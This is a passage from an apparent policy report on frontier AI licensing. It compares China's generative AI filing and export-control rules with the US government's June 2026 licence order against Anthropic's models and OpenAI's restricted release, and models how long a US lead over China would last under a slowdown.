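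Officials probably have more influence over a leading laboratory than the filing rules give them. In August 2026 ChinaTalk published a podcast with Sheehan and the technology writer Kevin Xu on how Beijing would handle a model capable of serious cyberattacks. According to the episode's notes, it would be "very bold and self-destructive behavior" for a Chinese laboratory to release such a model without warning the government. The notes do not settle whether officials who test models for content could learn to test them for hacking ability.

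### How many services have passed

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice on services filed in September and October 2026. The earlier figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

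| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not available |
| August 2024 | 188 | not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC accepted about 20 services a month in 2024, 37 a month in 2025 and 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. ABC Color points out that these figures count services rather than models or companies, and that one company can file several services.

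The CAC publishes approvals but not applications, withdrawals or waiting times, so outsiders cannot calculate the share of applicants that succeed. The published approvals do rule out a general halt like Europe's on genetically modified crops.

### What China's growth says about licensing

Chinese AI has grown quickly under this system, which is evidence against the claim that requiring approval before release must cripple an AI industry. The number of generative AI users in China rose from 602 million at the end of 2025 to more than 700 million by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Chinese start-ups significantly narrowed the gap with American developers over the summer, though the best Chinese models remain some months behind.

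China's record is much weaker evidence about the licences under debate in the United States. Its tests are closest to the lenient one of the three hypothetical licences, because many developers have passed them, and they include nothing like a strict limit on catastrophic risk. China's filing rules don't cover training or internal use, so they provide no evidence about a development licence.

Waiting for approval also does a Chinese developer less competitive harm in its home market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so the developer loses few customers there to American rivals, and its domestic competitors have to go through the same procedure. An American developer might not have that protection.

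Subsidies help offset any burden that filing imposes. Shanghai, for example, offers vouchers for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's 2026 call for applications. Meanwhile, American limits on chip exports have held Chinese developers back. Because so many other factors affect the industry's growth, nobody can tell whether the filing rules have noticeably slowed it.

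### Smaller firms

If the rules were driving out small companies, the national totals might not show it. The available evidence is about new companies entering the market. China gained 55,000 generative AI companies in the first half of 2026, 28% more than in the same period of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026). That count must use a loose definition, because the China Internet Network Information Centre found only 10,740 companies in total working on large models, agents, robotics and related fields in June. Neither figure includes companies that closed or products that founders dropped after reading the rules.

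Enforcement figures are also hard to interpret. The CAC dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a campaign against misuse of AI, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is more than ten times the number of filed services, but some of those products may have broken rules unrelated to filing, and the total does not separate small firms from large ones.

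The growth of local registration suggests that small firms cope by building on approved models. This lets a start-up avoid the harder tests, but it then depends on the company that supplies the model. In September and October 2026, 224 applications registered locally, while 133 services completed the national filing. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that licensing would have a similar effect, with many applications relying on a few models. But cost alone could produce the same pattern, since few start-ups anywhere can afford to train a large model.

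### The export-control draft of October 2026

The filing system governs which AI services Chinese users can reach, and a separate proposal would restrict exports of AI technology. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's export-control catalogue. The draft would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require companies to get a licence to export the other 17, according to the law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

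The prohibited group includes certain tools for generating malicious code and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category. For frontier models, the important item is in the licensed group. It covers a model's weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training or operation, if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it;
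- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export.

The computation test sets the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act, but no Chinese model released by the time the draft appeared had reached it. ChinaTalk (2026) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

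The parameter test already covers four models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they often build models that use only a small part of the network for each token. One of the Qwen models has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which, going by its name, about 95 billion are active at a time. By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, its developer would need an enormous amount of text to reach the computation threshold:

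10^26 / (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

That is 175 trillion tokens, ten times as many as a model with a trillion active parameters would need. A parameter threshold therefore covers large Chinese models that a compute threshold would miss, but it is easier to evade, since a developer can build a model just under 2 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk reports that the rankings may measure overall performance, specialised abilities, number of uses, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, and that the draft does not name an organisation to compile them. Different rankings often place the same models in different orders. A small, cheap model could qualify because many people use it, and a developer might not know that its model was covered until a new ranking came out.

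### Automatic licences for open-weight models

Most leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so a strict export licence could have ended their main way of winning users abroad. The draft avoids this by exempting technology that is already public and offering an "automatic" licence to developers that want to publish something new. The Commerce Ministry said that such exports could proceed once registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

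Ordinary sales abroad would mostly be exempt from licensing as well. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), foreigners could use a restricted model through an API, an app or an online service without an export licence. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export, though a Chinese company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

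It is not yet clear how automatic these licences would be. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that China has no established procedure for issuing them for technology. For imported goods, an automatic licence usually takes ten working days. If a commercial model's value halves every six months, as assumed earlier, it would lose about 5% of its value during that wait, which is inconvenient but far from a ban.

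Colville expects the government to monitor open releases more than obstruct them, but warns that the rules would let it delay or block a release whenever it chose. In that respect the proposal resembles the discretionary licence described earlier. The risk that new open-weight releases will suddenly stop is probably low for now, because publishing models is part of the leadership's AI strategy.

As of early December 2026, the government had not adopted the draft. The comment period closed on November 15, and on December 1 Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the scope as undecided. But a temporary registration requirement took effect on October 16 and applies to exports of all the listed technologies until the final catalogue replaces it. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or come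 under foreign control.

The first reported cases went quickly. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered, published technology openly and licensed it abroad, according to a state broadcaster's account reported in etnet's *玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). State media had an interest in reporting a smooth start, and two large companies may get faster treatment than an unknown one. Both were also registering, which does not require the ministry's permission under the temporary rule.

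## The US export-licence order of June 2026 and government clearance of new models

The United States applied export law to frontier models four months before China published its draft. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told one company, Anthropic, that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone, including Americans, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The government describes its later dealings with AI developers as voluntary, but several analysts call them licensing.

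### An executive order that disclaimed licensing

The government's main worry was hacking. In April Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and given it only to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences first. President Trump put off an executive order on voluntary reporting of advanced models because he did not want to threaten the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on June 2.

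Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Several agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

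Section 3(c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. Trump declined to create a licence, but he did not forbid agencies to impose one under their existing powers, which section 5 expressly preserves. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence ten days later without breaching the order, although most readers of section 3(c) would have expected the opposite.

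### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with extra safeguards against hacking. The company had tested Fable 5 with the government, which approved its deployment, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

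At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before exporting either model to any country or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials feared that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. Within hours Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept selling its older models.

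On June 26 Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for users on a list of "trusted partners". Around 100 organisations regained access to the model, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

On June 30 the department withdrew the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

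Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide from July 1 with new filters to block more cybersecurity tasks. The filters also blocked some routine programming, which the older Opus 4.8 model handled instead, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The settlement therefore disrupted ordinary customers' work too, and this disruption lasted longer than the shutdown.

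The models became available again through an exemption and then the withdrawal of the order, rather than through a licence from the department. Nobody outside the talks learned what an applicant would have had to show to get one.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

American export law treats some transfers inside the country as exports, which lawyers call deemed exports. If a company in California gives controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, that counts as sending the technology to India. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The June 12 requirement therefore covered foreign students in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers in Paris.

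An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. If a model had 50 million users in the United States and 5% of them were foreign persons, a nationality check that caught 99% of those foreign persons would still miss 25,000. Giving any one of them access could count as an unlicensed export. Anthropic faced possible criminal penalties and had no time to build any check, so it could be sure of complying only by shutting everyone out.

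Business customers made the problem worse. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many companies use a model through internal tools and automated agents, without anyone logging in. An American firm's software might send a request to Fable 5 and pass the answer to an employee in Toronto, and Anthropic would see only the American firm.

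The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, argues that the government knew all this and wanted Fable 5 off the market for Americans too. That is plausible, because a hacker in the United States could misuse the model as easily as one abroad. The terms of the partial exemption also support this argument. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes Lutnick's second letter, which exempted the foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed organisations from the licence requirement. By then officials were evidently deciding access more by employer than by nationality.

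### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department's legal authority for the order was doubtful. People who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive its weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law did not cover it.

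Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. That rule may justify refusing access to a Chinese agency, but it is a strange basis for refusing a civilian in a country such as Canada. His other basis was a provision of a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used that provision before, according to an export control expert cited in the Miami Herald.

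The government's best argument is that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled exports, even though the weights had not been transferred. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But this argument would cover only answers that contained such information. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that Lutnick's letter was aimed at the models and did not mention individual outputs.

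Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the requirement struck down. The department withdrew the requirement a week later, so the case was no longer urgent, but the department's broad interpretation of its own powers remained in place.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

The administration described the order as a last resort. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that Fable 5's safeguards could fail. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Sacks said the company refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety. An unnamed official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security.

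Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could already do what the government was worried about. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

The evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the weakness was. If the unnamed official's explanation is accurate, Fable 5 had to wait until the government had secured its own systems, so Anthropic could not have earned a licence by improving the model.

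Some critics suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Hostility may have influenced how harshly officials acted, but it can't be the whole explanation, because within two weeks they had also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

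### How far the order was a ban

For 18 days the licence requirement worked as a ban on the public's use of Fable 5, and for the first 14 it kept every customer from using Mythos 5. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, calls it a "de facto ban" in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. That fits this report's definition, but only for those two models and that period. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but it had no published test to pass and no date by which to expect an answer. Users could still turn to other models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

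The order restricted some of Anthropic's own staff but did not ban development. The department put no limit on training, and the company's American staff could keep working with both models, but its foreign staff could not use Mythos 5 until June 26 or Fable 5 until June 30. Rozenshtein warned that such a rule might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. He also thought that, if the rule lasted, American laboratories would struggle to recruit the foreign talent they depend on.

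The direct commercial damage was modest. On the earlier assumption that a model's value halves every six months, a wait of about 19 days until access returned on July 1 costs

1 − 2^(−0.62/6) ≈ 7%

of that value. A company that investors had recently valued at more than $900 billion can absorb such a loss, but any developer now has to allow for the chance that the government will recall a model days after approving it.

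Anthropic's most serious charge was that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that nobody can get around. Reddie agrees that such a standard is unattainable. If the department had insisted on it, nobody could have met the terms of the licence. The department instead accepted better filters and a set of promises, so its actual standard was lower than Anthropic feared, though it is still unknown.

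### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos 5, after showing the model to the government for about a month. It had planned an open launch, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* announced a preview for "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical.

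Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to a memo reported by The Decoder. OpenAI would send officials the names of prospective customers, and officials would respond. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the first group of customers numbered around 20 and that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not under such tight limits.

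On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. By then the public had waited 12 days, which by the same formula would reduce the model's value by less than 5%. The loss would be somewhat smaller still because the first partners were already using the model.

According to CNA, Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but disliked the government "picking the customers". The distinction is sound. A test of the model treats all buyers alike, and the developer can prepare for it. When officials approve buyers one at a time, they also decide which companies get a better tool weeks before their competitors, and a company left off the list may never find out why.

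The government could answer that somebody has to choose who gets a dangerous model first if defenders are to have it before attackers do. Anthropic itself chose Mythos's first users in April, and a company has its own reasons to favour large customers. A published rule would meet much of Altman's objection while still giving defenders a head start. For instance, any hospital, bank or power company that satisfied certain security standards could qualify for early access.

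### The case that this is licensing

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) makes the fullest case that such a system exists. Conner accepts that no single step created it, but points out that in June the administration forced Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks later a rival agreed to a restricted launch and waited for approval. He reads the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and on this view companies volunteer because they have seen what happens to one that refuses.

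People with very different politics have concluded that the US has an informal licensing regime for AI. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Ball had an interest in the matter, having just accepted a job at OpenAI (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). Rinehart (2026), writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, also sees "an ad hoc licensing regime".

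The administration can argue that government clearance of new models is not licensing, because its own order disclaims licensing and OpenAI described its preview as voluntary. Strictly speaking, it has a point, since no law prevented OpenAI from launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Only Anthropic faced a true licence requirement, which lasted 18 days.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before its launch. Lutnick had just shown that he could make a model's distribution unlawful in an afternoon, and a sensible company in that position waits for approval. In practice, GPT-5.6 therefore went through something very close to a release licence.

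It is harder to say whether that still holds. The argument is based on three models from two companies within a month, and OpenAI has since released Astra, so the arrangements have not stopped frontier releases. They most resemble the discretionary licence in the earlier comparison, with unknown criteria, no deadline and quick decisions so far.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration giving one political party's national committee early access to a new model and refusing the other, or holding back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to permit temporary restrictions on a model as long as the government discloses them and courts can review them. The MONITOR Act would write government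 approval of releases into law. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided that the process is set by statute, transparent and based on technical facts.

### What binds developers now

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Three sources told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The White House had still not published it by September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A start-up approaching the frontier may therefore not know what officials will want from it until it joins the framework.

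On September 29 Trump signed a two-page accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord covers training, which the June licence requirement did not, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

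The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the six companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will aim to hold a board committee review by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

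| Arrangement | Whom it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2 | Federal agencies | Binds agencies, not developers |
| Export-licence requirement of June 12 | Anthropic | None since June 30, but the Commerce Department may reimpose it |
| Anthropic's undertakings of June 30 | Anthropic | A breach could bring the licence requirement back |
| Testing framework of August | Companies that choose to join | Officially voluntary |
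| Accord of September 29 and its deadlines | Six companies | None |

As of early December 2026, none of these federal arrangements legally requires an American developer to get approval before training or releasing a frontier model, though state laws such as California's impose other duties. A developer that ignored a request to wait would risk another letter from the Commerce Department, which a court might not quickly strike down. Anthropic faces the greatest risk, because Lutnick has already named the conditions under which he would restore its licence requirement.

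## Whether rivals would overtake a country that slows down alone

On June 13, 2026, the day after Anthropic switched off its two best models, the Beijing start-up Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said it was as good as anything OpenAI and Anthropic then had on sale. He added that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Set out in full, the argument behind that remark has five premises:

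1. A strict licence slows domestic developers.
2. Foreign rivals do not slow by the same amount.
3. The rivals therefore catch up, or companies, researchers and customers move to them.
4. A country that loses its lead in AI loses a strategic advantage.
5. The lost advantage outweighs whatever safety the licence provided.

To defeat the argument, a supporter of licensing needs to refute only one of these claims. President Trump usually stresses the value of a lead. When he rejected a slowdown in September, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Sacks stresses how easily the lead could disappear. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts".

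Whether China would catch up depends on the size of the American lead, how much licensing would slow American progress, and how much that slowdown would also slow progress in China.

### How long a lead would last

Suppose the United States is *L* months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same pace. A licence then cuts the American pace to a fraction *s* of what it was, while China continues as before. Each month China gains 1 − *s* months, so it draws level after

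L / (1 − s) months

With a lead of 6.5 months and the American pace cut by half, that takes 13 months. Now suppose that a share *a* of the American slowdown passes to China, for example because Chinese developers have fewer new American methods to copy. China then gains only (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) months each month, and draws level after

L / ((1 − s)(1 − a)) months

If half of the slowdown passes on to China, China would catch up in 26 months instead of 13. The table shows how long it would take under other assumptions.

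| American pace | 4-month lead, nothing passes on | 6.5-month lead, nothing passes on | 6.5-month lead, half passes on | 9-month lead, half passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of normal | 40 | 65 | 130 | 180 |
| 75% | 16 | 26 | 52 | 72 |
| 50% | 8 | 13 | 26 | 36 |
| Complete stop | 4 | 6.5 | 13 | 18 |

A mild slowdown would take years to use up even a short lead. If the United States developed AI at 75% of its normal pace for a year, it would lose three months of its lead over China, assuming China did not slow down as a result. A licence that stopped development completely would use up a short lead within months. Congress could also lift a restriction before China caught up.

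The formula can hold even if progress isn't steady. If better models speed up research, China would get the same boost later, when it reached the same level. If China gets a smaller boost because it has fewer chips, the formula is too pessimistic for the United States.

Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because a developer that has been copying the leader must rely on its own research once it reaches the front. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart and would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The Chinese laboratory would then work at about 53% of the full American pace, slightly faster than an American laboratory at half speed but slower than one at 75%. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier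 Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than people assume if the fear is that China would push the frontier a long way by itself.

### Delays that cost the lead once, and delays that recur

A release licence doesn't have to slow development. Suppose the authority takes three months to review each model and the company works on the next one in the meantime. Every American model then reaches the public three months late, so the lead in released models falls from 6.5 months to 3.5 and stays there. The lead in models that companies use internally doesn't change.

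Even the public lead might shrink by less than that. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese developers learn from American models after release. If American companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less material to learn from, and the balance between them might hardly change. The argument is convincing for what Chinese developers learn from released models, but it doesn't apply to their own discoveries or to what they learn from published research, departing employees or theft.

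A wait that comes before training is more expensive because it recurs. Suppose each generation of models takes six months to develop, and a company must wait three months for a development licence before it can start on the next. Six months of progress then take nine months, which means a pace of two thirds. A lead of 6.5 months would last

6.5 / (1 − 2/3) = 19.5 months

Dario Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop its successor. The wait would recur with each new model, but each would delay the company by less than three months because it could continue development using its older models.

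### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures the American lead over China with its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached its score. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was about seven and a half months behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

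Comparing one Chinese model with one American model gives only an approximate gap. Epoch gives DeepSeek's score a margin of error of about three points either way. The best American score rose by about that much between April and August 2025, so the margin equals roughly four months of American progress. Models also come out at intervals, and a Chinese score usually falls between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 notes that matching it to the nearest American model above or below overstates or understates the gap, and prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' scores.

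The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends even more on the choice of tests. In May 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady gap. But Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, like CAISI, found a larger gap on questions that developers had not seen. He put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He suspects that Chinese laboratories are training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to.

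Other measurements suggested that the gap had narrowed by the middle of the year. The UK's AI Security Institute found the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, scoring 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). That percentage can't be converted into months, because the last few points on a test may take as long to gain as the previous 20.

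The newest evidence suggests the gap has stopped narrowing. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry puts the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on that measure, level with that of closed models six to seven months earlier. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall gap could grow to nine months. The best American model then scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese model scored 47, though the firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

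All these figures date models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Most of this evidence fits a lead of six to nine months, which is also Sacks's range.

### The gap in computing power

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones, but the ratio depends on what is being compared. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls, cites an analysis in which the chips Huawei makes provide 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA's in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Other estimates compare the computing power each country's developers can use, wherever the chips came from.

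| Comparison | American advantage | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power each country produces | About 50 to 1 | 80,000 Hours |
| NVIDIA's output and Huawei's, 2026 | 25 to 1 | Anthropic |
| Computing power available to the top laboratories, including what Chinese ones rent abroad | 16 to 1 | ChinaTalk |
| All AI computing power | 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| One leading laboratory in each country | 3.5 to 1 | Parrack |

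The ratio of 16 to 1 comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, IFP estimated that such an advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power for safety's sake, they would lose about three months of lead. This is why ChinaTalk thinks limits on computing power would take away a chunk of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. But if the laboratories gave up three quarters, they would lose 6.5 months, which is the whole lead by several measures, unless Chinese developers also slowed down.

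Parrack's estimate leads to a similar result. If 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power. An American laboratory that gave up half its computing power would keep about 70% of its speed and still be a third faster than its Chinese counterpart at equal capability.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while American companies could not. If five American laboratories split nine units of computing power equally and China put its single unit into one project, each American laboratory would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. Under the square-root rule, each would be about a third faster before any slowdown, so even slowing to 70% of its normal speed would put it behind. The Chinese government has shown little sign of merging its competing AI companies,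 but an American slowdown would make a merger more tempting.

### What Chinese developers get from the United States

The Chinese government is unlikely to slow its developers down just because the United States asks. The state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September call for a slower pace as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If an American slowdown also slows China, it will be because Chinese developers depend on the United States for chips, ideas and models to copy.

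Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and China cannot buy those machines. China also cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese suppliers provided the memory for only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will therefore supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some of these chips arrive legally, including more than a million NVIDIA gaming graphics cards that Chinese firms bought this year, which fall just under the limits in the export rules. Others are smuggled, and one smuggling network put a made-up brand's labels on NVIDIA chips.

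Chinese companies rent most of the American computing power they use. Export rules stop NVIDIA from selling its best chips to a Chinese company but did not stop that company from renting them in a foreign data centre. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives of training data in each of their suitcases. They had rented about 300 servers there, and sending the data over the internet could have taken months.

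Chinese developers also save money by working a few months behind. They can read what American researchers publish and skip the experiments that failed. ChinaTalk notes that American laboratories pay a premium for the newest training data and practice tasks, which suppliers sell more widely and far more cheaply months later. A company that waits can get the same result for less.

The most disputed channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude models in three months. IFP estimated that Chinese models should be 13 months behind and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, as much as they would gain from having four times as many chips. The estimate rests on scarce evidence, mainly DeepSeek's published experiments on distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk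 estimates that following the Americans saves China somewhat more than 6.5 months in total, and concludes that China would otherwise be 13 or 14 months behind.

Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence attributes China's progress to its engineers' growing expertise and their skill at fitting models to the available hardware. He thinks this casts doubt on whether American supremacy will last. ChinaTalk replies that American laboratories can run many more experiments and so should find more improvements, and that Chinese innovations also spread to them.

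The steadiness of the gap is some evidence that Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. The United States has far more computing power, so if the two countries were working independently, the American lead would normally grow. Chinese developers have instead stayed within about a year of the frontier since 2023. But nobody has measured what share of an American slowdown would carry over to China. IFP's figure is for the share of the gap that distillation closes, so the 50% in the lead calculation is only an illustration.

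### What would weaken the dependence

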